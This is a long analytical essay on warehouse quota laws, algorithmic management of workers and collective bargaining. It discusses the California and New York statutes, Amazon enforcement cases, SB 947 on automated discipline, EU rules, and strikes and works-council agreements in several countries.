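Workers who believe that a quota made them miss a meal or rest break, or violate a safety rule, can request 90 days of their own speed data. The employer must supply the data, including any record of time not spent on tasks, within 21 days. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of their first such request in a year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Workers can also sue for a court order to make the employer comply, and recover their legal costs if they win.

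Under the law, if a worksite or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the warehouse industry's average, safety or workers' compensation officials must tell the Labor Commissioner, who decides whether to investigate its quotas. In 2023, Amazon's national warehouse injury rate was 1.35 times the industry average, which Amazon's own injuries raise. That rate would have been below the threshold, though the Amazon warehouses with the highest rates could still reach it.

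### Amazon's $5.9 million penalty

In May 2024 the Labor Commissioner cited Amazon over two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media reports 46,697 violations in Moreno Valley and 12,320 in Redlands. The penalty was $100 per violation, or $5,901,700 in total. KQED reports in *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers, so the penalty was about $2,000 per worker.

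The commissioner cited Amazon for allegedly failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. Carrie Stone, who worked at the Moreno Valley site, said her manager wrote her up for missing the target by 1% on a day when she did not know what the target was. The citations did not depend on whether the quotas left workers time to use the toilet, so they did not test the law's limits on quotas.

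Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas (Fortune, 2024) and told the commissioner that it needed no quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner answered that the law's definition covers any speed that workers must reach to avoid discipline. This reading seems right for Stone, whose manager could tell her how far she had fallen short. Amazon's weekly ranking is a harder case, because the law defines a quota as covering a period no longer than a shift. If a ranking does not count as a quota, employers can avoid the law by replacing targets with rankings, but if it does, they have to disclose a number that they won't have until the week ends.

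Amazon appealed. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024), the appeals would probably take years. Before issuing the citations, the commissioner's office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those that broke the law a chance to correct their practices. CalMatters (2024) reports 168 complaints in 2022, nearly 100 site visits and citations against four other employers. The commissioner said that Amazon "declined to engage".

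These figures measure enforcement, so they cannot show whether anyone got more rest. Researchers could compare injury rates before and after 2022 at the same companies' warehouses in California and in states without such a law. The Shift Project made a similar comparison between workers in Seattle and those in other cities. Researchers would need a survey to measure toilet access, because injury logs do not cover it.

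### New York and other states

New York copied much of California's law. Section 782 of its labour law (reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 782*, 2023) has the same rule on toilets and walking time, and the same gap in its sentence on discipline. Unlike California's version, the section does not mention quotas that conflict with safety laws.

New York, however, gives workers more information. Employers must send workers an updated description of a quota within two business days of changing it, according to Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes*. When they discipline a worker, they must tell her which quota applied. Workers can also request combined speed data for people doing similar work at the same site. A picker warned for missing a quota could then see whether most of her colleagues also fell short of it.

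In December 2024 New York added the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which took effect on 1 June 2025. Covered employers must run programmes to reduce musculoskeletal injuries and have an ergonomist evaluate the risks, according to Holmes and Deker in *New York Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Approved*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the evaluation must include the pace of work. Employers must also consult workers and their representatives while developing the programme, and the state labour department or the attorney general can penalise employers that do not comply, according to Gutstein and Abramov (2025).

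The newer law addresses the cause of injuries more directly than a disclosure rule does, because it requires the employer to examine what a quota of, say, 400 picks an hour does to workers' backs. A disclosure rule lets a warehouse announce that quota and leave workers to prove that it stops them from taking breaks. But examining the harm doesn't guarantee that the employer will reduce it. Amazon's internal teams had already studied pace and injuries, and its leaders rejected several of the remedies they proposed.

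Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have also passed warehouse quota laws, and senators proposed a federal one in 2024. Helme (2025), in *The ‘Humanisation of Work’ Principle*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, notes that supporters of the federal bill talked about dignity and said that companies treat workers like cogs in a machine, while the provisions of such laws mostly concern transparency and existing rights to breaks. This criticism is fair for the first laws in California and New York, but less so for the federal bill, which would require ergonomic programmes with measures such as a slower pace or job rotation.

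### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California has also regulated what happens after software flags a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. An employer cannot use the system's output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

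The law defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. This definition appears broader than the EU's definition of AI. A program that ranks pickers and recommends warnings for the slowest 5% would probably qualify. But the law excludes calculators, databases and datasets, so an employer might argue that a plain list of pick rates is not covered.

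Employers must notify the worker in writing when they announce a decision that relied primarily on such a system. The notice must state that a person reviewed the decision and whom to contact. The worker can then request a description of the data about them that the system used. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that an employer used a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps enforcement, because a worker cannot know how much weight a manager gave to a score.

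Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were used to make decisions about them. SB 947 requires notice only after a system has contributed to a worker's discipline or dismissal, so a picker who has not yet had a warning gets no notice.

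The legislature weakened SB 947 further before it passed. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages and obtain the last 12 months of their own data that the system had mainly used. The final law gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to public officials. In the summer of 2026 the bill still required an independent investigation to corroborate a decision, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill as part of a coalition. The final version drops that requirement and lets the reviewer rely on the same data the system used.

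A separate California law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. It takes effect in January 2027 and seems to cover software that scores an employee's mood from a phone call. The law exempts tools that ensure safety, so an employer could argue that cameras to detect drowsy drivers are still allowed.

### What a reviewer can find out

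Suppose software flags 100 workers for too much idle time. In two cases it has added up the minutes wrongly, in ten the equipment broke down, and in 20 the worker would have stayed within the limit but for toilet trips. The other 68 have no good reason. How many of the 32 mistaken or unfair cases a reviewer can find depends on the evidence:

| What the reviewer checks | Cases the reviewer can find |
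|---|---|
| The scan log | 2 |
| The scan log and equipment fault records | 12 |
| Both records and the worker's explanation | up to 32 |

A reviewer who sees only the scan log can catch arithmetic errors. In the other 30 cases, rechecking the log only confirms the gap. SB 947 appears to allow this kind of review, since it lets the reviewer use either the system's own data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. A regulator might argue that an idle-time total without reasons is "incomplete", but the law does not expressly require the reviewer to look for what is missing.

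Even a full review does not change the employer's standard. The Amazon worker in DuPont, Washington, had a chance to explain the toilet trips to a manager, which is more than SB 947 requires. The worker still received a warning because the manager applied a rule that excused only part of the time spent on them.

SmarterArticles relates this problem to "quasi-automation", a term the researcher Ben Wagner introduced in 2019 for systems where people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Warehouse supervisors usually have several tasks to handle at once, and the blog cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey which found that people in this situation become complacent about automated systems.

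Counting how often reviewers reject the software's output would help show whether they decide anything, but a low rate could also mean the software is usually right. An employer could learn more by mixing invented cases with known faults into the real ones. If reviewers approve a warning for someone whose scanner was broken all morning, they are not really checking. The employer would also have to make sure that reviewers can reject a warning without harming their own performance ratings.

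### Cost and vague wording

Employers object to the work such laws create. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at Ogletree Deakins, said of California's new AI laws that "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" was unrealistic. The objection is strongest for a small firm that uses many minor tools, and Newsom vetoed SB 7 over a similar concern.

Review seems to take a modest amount of time in a large warehouse. If software flags the slowest 5% of 1,000 workers every week and each case takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours a week. That is less than half of one full-time job, while the workers together put in roughly 40,000 hours. If the reviews still take too much time, the employer can flag fewer people.

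Vague wording is a more serious problem, because an employer cannot easily tell in advance whether it relies "primarily" on a score or whether a quota "prevents" someone from using the toilet. Large firms can pay lawyers to interpret these words, while smaller ones may abandon harmless tools or ignore the law. The vagueness also weakens workers' claims, since a manager can say the score was only one of several considerations.

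A fixed number would be clearer. The legislature could, for example, require every quota to leave at least 40 minutes free in an eight-hour shift for someone working at a stated normal pace. Employers and inspectors could then check quotas with a calculator. But the pregnant picker needs an hour, so the law would also have to give individual workers who need more time a right to it. It would have to say who determines the normal pace, too.

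### Proving that a pace is dangerous

Safety regulators can act against a dangerous pace of work without a quota law. The United States has no general federal standard for ergonomics, so OSHA relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause serious harm. In early 2023 it cited several Amazon warehouses after referrals from federal prosecutors in New York. State regulators in Washington and Minnesota issued ergonomic citations the same year. According to Helme, OSHA recommended job rotation, less repetition and an acceptable pace of work.

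In December 2024 Amazon settled the federal ergonomic cases for $145,000 and agreed to take ergonomic measures across the company. That commitment matters far more than the money, which is about a fortieth of the California penalty for failing to disclose quotas. The settlement spared OSHA the risk of losing, but it meant that no judge in those cases decided whether Amazon's pace of work was hazardous.

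Washington State took the question of whether Amazon's required pace was hazardous to a judge, who dismissed the state's claims after hearing Amazon's criticism of Project Soteria. Helme cites an October 2024 report that an appeal to the state's Superior Court would follow. The ruling supports Amazon's position, but it found only that regulators had failed to prove a hazard, not that the pace was safe. Like Amazon's own researchers, the regulators had difficulty isolating the effect of the required pace.

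A quota law avoids much of this difficulty. To prove that a warehouse broke the disclosure rule, California's commissioner needs only the quota and evidence that workers never received it. Proving that a quota leaves no time for breaks takes some arithmetic and a reasonable estimate of working speed. Neither requires the commissioner to show that anyone got hurt. But a quota that passes both tests could still lead to back injuries, and only a safety rule would then apply.

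New South Wales, in Australia, has made the general duty more specific. Its amended work safety law requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that digital systems that allocate work do not put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses must consider whether a system creates excessive workloads, measures performance unreasonably or monitors people too closely. A regulator can therefore examine the software before anyone is injured. The law also lets union officials with entry permits inspect such systems when they suspect a breach. Business groups objected that these inspections could expose confidential information and that it was unclear what counted as an "unreasonable" measure.

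### Europe's rules on software and safety

The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates how delivery and ride-hailing apps manage people. It restricts what data platforms can collect and requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also assess the risks their automated systems pose to employees' safety and mental health, and must not use those systems to put undue pressure on employees. These rules could apply to a ranking that penalizes riders for resting, but the directive does not cover ordinary warehouses.

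Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published two days before the deadline, still urged governments to do so.

The AI Act covers a much wider range of employers but a narrower range of software. Many scan logs and simple productivity rules, for example, seem to fall outside its definition of AI. The Act classes AI used to recruit, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk, along with AI used to monitor their performance or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Employers must tell workers about these systems and have competent people oversee them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

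The Commission is also planning a Quality Jobs Act and began consulting unions and employers on it in December 2025. The consultation included algorithmic management, so the Act could extend some protections beyond platforms.

### Adapting work to the worker

Helme argues that Europe may already have the rule it needs. Article 13 of the Working Time Directive requires employers to take account of "the general principle of adapting work to the worker" when they organise patterns of work, and mentions work at a predetermined rate. Helme traces the principle to a 1970s movement that objected to employers treating people as parts of a machine. The EU's Court of Justice has never interpreted the principle.

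Helme reads the law as requiring employers to adapt work to people's physical and psychological needs and to the needs of particular individuals, who could include a picker whose sore back does not amount to a legal disability. A court would first ask whether the pace of work failed to meet those needs. If it did, the employer could try to justify the pace by showing that it served a legitimate aim, was a suitable way to achieve that aim and went no further than necessary.

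Helme makes a fairly strong case for Amazon. A German court noted that one Amazon warehouse had about four hours to process goods, sent out 153 packages a minute and had to coordinate some 2,200 workers. The court considered the pace moderate. Common targets can also distribute work fairly, and managers can use them to train people. Some workers enjoy the competition, and Amazon offers short stretching breaks and games at workstations.

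Amazon would probably find the necessity test the hardest to meet. A court could ask why the company does not hire more people or promise slower deliveries. The directive's preamble says that workers' safety and health should not give way to purely economic considerations, which suggests that cost alone would be a poor defence. But the Court of Justice has accepted some business aims in other employment cases, and it might accept on-time delivery too.

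Helme applies the same test to the delivery company Foodora, which gave riders with the best scores first choice of shifts. The score depended partly on weekend evening work and average weekly hours, so riders who rested could lose both points and convenient shifts. Helme argues that Foodora could have paid more for unpopular hours instead. The company also removed riders who missed three shifts, so it had less need to lower their scores for missed shifts as well. Foodora could reply that meal deliveries are concentrated in the evenings, and that higher pay for most of its busy hours would make the business unprofitable.

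The argument would let European workers challenge a pace that leaves time for breaks but still wears people out, which the first American quota laws do not allow. It has two main weaknesses. Employers have to "take account" of the principle, which may demand less than meeting every need. Helme also relies heavily on the US Senate committee's findings, while a European court would need evidence from the warehouse in question. Helme accepts that the result would depend on evidence and degree.

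Helme also thinks that an employer can adapt work properly only if workers help to organise it. Amazon's Dragonfly programme lets workers use an app to suggest improvements, such as moving a package scanner or adding sensors to warn forklift drivers. Helme doubts this is enough, since there is little sign that Amazon consults workers about the rates themselves.

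## Strikes, bargaining and consultation

A worker who uses Amazon's Dragonfly app can suggest a better place for a scanner but has no vote on how many items to scan. Workers' say over a target depends on what the employer must do before changing it. Suppose a warehouse wants to raise its quota from 330 picks an hour to 360, which would leave a picker working at a normal pace no time for rest. If the warehouse only has to inform the pickers, it can post a notice. If it has to consult them, it must explain the plan and consider their objections, but it can then go ahead. If it needs their agreement, the quota stays at 330 until they or their representatives consent.

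A strike can win workers more than the law gives them. A firm that is legally required only to notify its staff may concede much more when a strike leaves its customers' shelves empty. How long the gain lasts and whom it covers then depend on the wording of the settlement.

### The moulders at Watertown

The US Army introduced stopwatch timing at its Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts without asking the moulders whether they would accept it. Officers had already tried parts of Taylor's system at several Army factories with almost no resistance, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), an essay in a Swedish journal on working life. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* recounts that in August 1911 a worker in the Watertown foundry refused to work against a stopwatch. The arsenal dismissed him, and the other moulders walked out for about a week to demand an end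 to the timing.

The moulders worked for the government, and Congress controlled its budget, so their main leverage was political. A week without castings was probably not much of a threat to the Army in peacetime. The House of Representatives set up a special committee, which questioned Taylor at length. Its 1912 report recommended no legislation, but in 1915 Congress barred the Army from using its funding to pay the salary of any manager who timed workers with a stopwatch, or to pay bonuses for output on top of regular wages. These limits lasted until 1949.

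The ban therefore gave the moulders stronger protection than a right to agree, since no manager could bargain it away. But it covered only government workplaces, and private firms went on adopting Taylor's methods. Kikim Media's documentary *Stopwatch* concludes that labour leaders could not stop the spread of these methods. The ban also applied to a measuring tool and a form of pay, not to the pace of work. A foreman could still demand too much by guesswork, and without a time study the moulders had less evidence to prove him wrong.

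### Seventeen days at Woolworths

In November 2024 more than 1,500 workers went on strike at four Australian warehouses that supply Woolworths supermarkets. HRCareer's *Supermarket strike broken* reports that the dispute centred on the company's "Coaching and Productivity Framework", which tracked workers' performance. Woolworths compared their speed with an "engineered standard", its term for the performance expected at each site. The United Workers Union wanted higher pay and an end to discipline for people who fell short of 100% of the standard. LiSTNR's *Woolworths makes a deal with strikers after losing $140 million* reports that the union's national secretary, Tim Kennedy, also wanted workers to have a say in how such systems set the speed of work. Woolworths answered that supply chains around the world commonly use AI to manage productivity.

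The strikers timed the strike well, with Christmas a month away. Woolworths Group (2024) told investors that the dispute had cost it about A$140 million in sales and A$50–60 million in operating profit by 8 December. If all 1,500 strikers worked full time at the skilled rate paid at one of the warehouses, an 11% rise would cost the company about A$11 million a year, so the lost profit would have covered the rise for roughly five years. A full-time worker on that rate gave up about A$3,200 in basic pay by striking.

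On 6 December, Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, ruled that picket lines at the warehouses were unlawful, which weakened the strikers' position. The union denied any link with the picketers, according to AAP's *Industrial umpire to rule on Woolies warehouse stoush*. On 7 December, the union's members accepted an offer of about 11% more pay over three years and a new clause on performance.

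Australian Seniors News' *Breakthrough in Woolworths warehouse strike negotiations* quotes the union as saying that, under the clause, workers "will not be disciplined for the speed that they can work at". The contract for one of the sites, the Fair Work Commission's *Melbourne South Regional Distribution Centre Enterprise Agreement 2024*, gives narrower protection. Woolworths may not discipline workers "solely" for missing the engineered standard, provided that they are working to the best of their ability. To meet that condition, workers must follow the method they were trained in, attend training, make a reasonable effort and minimise "excessive gaps".

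| Worker at Melbourne South | Protection under the clause |
|---|---|
| Follows the trained method but reaches only 85% of the standard | Yes |
| Works fast but often leaves for the toilet | Unclear, because the contract does not define an excessive gap |
| Is still on probation | No |
| Has a bad back, and the company is assessing whether they can do the job at all | No |

The clause most helps a healthy worker who is slow. The pregnant picker's difficulty is her absences, and a manager could still argue that she has not minimised her gaps. But she would have a better chance of contesting a warning than an American picker without a union. Woolworths must investigate before it issues one, and she can bring a union delegate to the meeting. If she and the company still disagree, either side can ask the commission for a binding decision.

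Kennedy's demand for a say in the system had less success. The productivity clause leaves Woolworths to calculate the standard. The company must consult workers about major changes only after it has made a "definite decision", and the contract's list of major changes includes job losses, working hours and retraining, but not a faster pace. Woolworths could apparently raise the standard by 10% without consulting anyone. Union delegates sit on a monthly joint committee that reviews performance figures and discusses the fair rotation of tasks. The three figures named for review are on-time delivery, stock accuracy and labour cost per carton. Delegates could also ask for figures on injuries and missed breaks, but the contract does not oblige Woolworths to supply them.

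Scott (2024), in *Australia*, a polemic for the World Socialist Web Site, calls the settlement a sellout that met none of the strikers' demands. This is an overstatement, since many slow workers now have a defence they can take to a tribunal. Scott also objects that the union ended the strike before members could examine the proposed agreement. The contract's pay table refers to a later "yes vote", so workers still had to approve the final wording, but by then they had returned to work and lost most of their leverage.

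There is little public evidence of how managers have applied the clause since. If it works, warnings for slow work should have become rarer after December 2024, without a matching rise in warnings for gaps.

### Amazon's unions without a contract

American unions at Amazon are still fighting for the right to negotiate. In April 2022, workers at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York City, voted to join the Amazon Labor Union. More than 5,000 people worked there, according to The Stand (2026), a union-backed news site. The union joined the much larger Teamsters in 2024. Amazon refused to bargain, and four years after the vote, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the refusal was illegal and ordered the company to negotiate.

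The order also allowed Amazon to challenge the election in court (Keating, *NLRB Clears Path for Amazon to Challenge Staten Island Union Certification*, 2026). Amazon says the board's approval of the election was "wrong on the facts and the law" (Smith, *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company’s Objections*, 2026). The case is before the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which refused in June, without giving reasons, to transfer it to the court that covers New York (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon’s Challenge to NYC Union Victory Stays in Fifth Circuit*, 2026). In October 2026 the board was still urging the court to reject Amazon's challenge.

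In a second case, most of a group of workers at a delivery centre in San Francisco had signed up with the Teamsters by 2024. In June 2026 a labour board judge ordered Amazon to bargain with the union, and Amazon is appealing. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Ordered by NLRB Judge to Recognize Union in San Francisco* (2026) notes that the ruling depends on a 2023 precedent called Cemex, which requires an employer to either recognise a union that has majority support or promptly seek an election.

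The Cemex precedent may not last. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the board, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that the board will reconsider union-friendly decisions from the Biden years. The Supreme Court declined in October to hear Cemex's appeal, which leaves the order against the company in place but does not stop the board from changing the rule for others.

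Strikes have put little visible pressure on Amazon. On 2 September 2026 the Teamsters (2026) announced a one-day strike at a warehouse in Riverside, California, which they call the company's largest in the country. Amazon said the action caused no disruption and accused the union of misleading the public, according to KESQ's *Teamsters target Amazon site for protest, company denies any disruption* (2026). Workers at Rock Tavern, New York, struck later that month. In October more than 500 drivers in Torrance, California, demanded recognition of their union, and drivers and warehouse workers were still demanding it at a Cyber Monday rally in Los Angeles on 30 November, according to *Teamsters Rally at Atwater Amazon Facility* (2026).

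Amazon's size helps to explain the contrast with Woolworths. Many Woolworths shops ran short of stock when four warehouses closed, but Amazon can probably send orders through other buildings if one stops operating. JFK8's 5,000 workers are less than 1% of Amazon's American workforce.

None of these campaigns appears to have produced a contract by early December 2026, so none has changed a picking target or an idle-time rule. Even a final court victory would only require Amazon to negotiate in good faith. American law does not require an employer to accept any particular proposal, so the workers would still need enough bargaining power to win lower picking targets.

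### Ten-minute delivery in India

Indian delivery riders won a quicker but perhaps less substantial concession. Unions of app workers called strikes on two days in late December 2025 to demand an end to ten-minute grocery delivery, which they said pushed riders to take risks in traffic. The companies replied that their speed came from small warehouses close to customers, so riders did not need to rush. In January 2026, after the labour minister intervened, the delivery company Blinkit dropped the ten-minute promise from its advertising.

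The strikes drew public attention at the busiest time of the year, which probably mattered more than the orders they stopped. Customers who no longer expect their groceries in 10 minutes may complain less about a delivery that takes 15. But riders gain little if the app assigns as many orders as before and their pay still depends on finishing them quickly. To tell whether the work became safer, researchers would need data on riding speeds, hourly pay and accidents before and after the change.

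### Sensors at a German logistics company

In Germany, an employer must get the works council's approval, not just consult it, before introducing technology that could monitor workers' performance. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied how this worked at a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp.

Managers wanted to use sensors, some of them worn on the body, to analyse manual work. Each sensor produced 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second. Software used this data to recognise movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and to calculate walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward movements. It could also have monitored individual workers live.

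A committee of the central works council examined the software, and the company tested it at four sites whose local works councils had consented. The two sides then signed an agreement with these main limits: workers could refuse to take part, the company could use the data only anonymously, and nobody would take measurements during breaks. Management also assured workers that the project would not lead to job cuts.

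Workers still had doubts, and some called themselves "lab rats". Process engineers told the researchers that workers who distrust such measurements leave the sensors off, remove them from the measuring points or deliberately work more slowly. The company needed accurate data, so these tactics gave workers some leverage of their own. Most eventually cooperated because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, although few understood what the measurements were for.

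The results led to proposals that could reduce strain, including new racks where people had to bend too far and layouts that cut unnecessary walking. But once the company had its data, engineers and local managers worked out the improvements without the workers. Krzywdzinski and colleagues warn that such systems could make workers' knowledge seem unnecessary, even when no individual is being monitored.

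Anonymity also leaves a gap in workers' protection. The company intended to use figures from its best sites to set targets for the others. If one warehouse handles 20% more goods per hour and the rest have to match it, everyone at those sites may have to work faster, even though no manager can see any individual's speed. An agreement on pace would have to limit the site's target as well as the use of personal data.

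The study covers only one company. The researchers formally interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, but spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit. They may therefore have missed complaints that people would not voice on the shop floor.

Some works councils outside warehouses have gone further. Since 2016, Deutsche Telekom's works council and management have signed a series of agreements on digital technology that give works councils a veto over new AI systems. Works councils need expertise to use such a veto well, and CEPS praises a 2021 German law that lets them bring in outside technical experts when needed.

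### An experiment in three factories

Employers might accept consultation more readily if it did not reduce productivity. In the OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested this at three German manufacturers. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, which the research team could alter in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the technology.

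It is encouraging that the people who have to work under the system and the people who pay for it agreed on a design that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. Their agreement also fits the evidence from Gap's shops and from trials of extra breaks, where changes that helped workers did not reduce output.

But the participants judged only a simulation, which is a weaker test than months of real production. A worker can tell from a simulation whether the instructions are confusing or the pace feels rushed, but not whether the job will hurt their back after a year. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, and in other industries and countries, before anyone relies on the result.

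The choice of Germany matters too, because works councils there can block a monitoring system, which gives managers a good reason to take their objections seriously. In a country where managers only have to consult workers, the same discussion could end very differently. An experiment could test this by giving workers a veto in half of the groups and only a right to comment in the others.

### Complaints in the Nordic countries

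Unions are unusually strong in the Nordic countries, yet their members report many of the same problems as workers elsewhere. *Computer in command* (2024) describes a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. FEPS, a centre-left European foundation, conducted it with several Nordic think tanks. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% worked under at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, more work and more stress, and were more worried about their jobs.

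The survey cannot show that the software caused these problems, and because it did not include non-members, it cannot show how much worse conditions might have been without a union. It does suggest that high union membership is not enough to prevent such problems. A union that negotiates wages every few years may have no say when a software update changes how fast people work.

### The case against bargaining

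Employers worry that negotiation delays useful technology. At LogisticsCorp, the works councils gave their approval only after a legal review, a pilot at four sites and a further agreement. A competitor without a works council could have started at once. The delay sometimes harms workers as well as employers, for example if workers have to wait for better racks.

Skipping negotiation can cost more than negotiating. Suppose, for illustration, that a system like Woolworths' framework saves A$10 million a year. Delaying it six months for talks would forgo A$5 million in savings, at most a tenth of the profit Woolworths lost to the strike. Talks might not have prevented that strike, which was also about pay. Agreement can also make a system work better, because LogisticsCorp could get accurate measurements only from workers who were willing to cooperate.

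Critics can also point out that bargaining reaches few of the people who need it. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and many small German firms have no works council. Strikes work best for people whose absence quickly stops the business, which excludes many cleaners, couriers and temporary workers. Contracts can extend the benefits to some other workers. At Melbourne South, Woolworths must give agency workers the same pay and conditions as its own staff. A dispute can also lead to a law that covers people who did not strike, as the Watertown dispute did for other government workers.

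The most troubling objection is that workers themselves may choose terms that harm some of them. A union usually negotiates pay and working conditions together, so it can trade one for the other. Suppose 100 pickers vote on an extra dollar an hour in return for a higher quota. Ninety can meet the quota and vote yes. The ten who vote no include a picker with a damaged shoulder, another with Crohn's disease and a third who is pregnant. The vote is democratic, but it leaves those ten worse off and perhaps out of a job.

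Unions often protect such workers, as some seem to have done in poultry plants. Some trades between pay and effort are also reasonable, since adults may prefer a harder job with higher wages, but workers who are paid a bonus still need to use the toilet.

Australian law already prevents some entitlements from being bargained away. It guarantees every employee certain minimum entitlements, such as annual leave, and these apply wherever the Melbourne South contract is less generous, even if a majority votes for less. A minimum right to toilet breaks and recovery time, with more for those who need it, could work the same way, and the union could bargain for anything above it.
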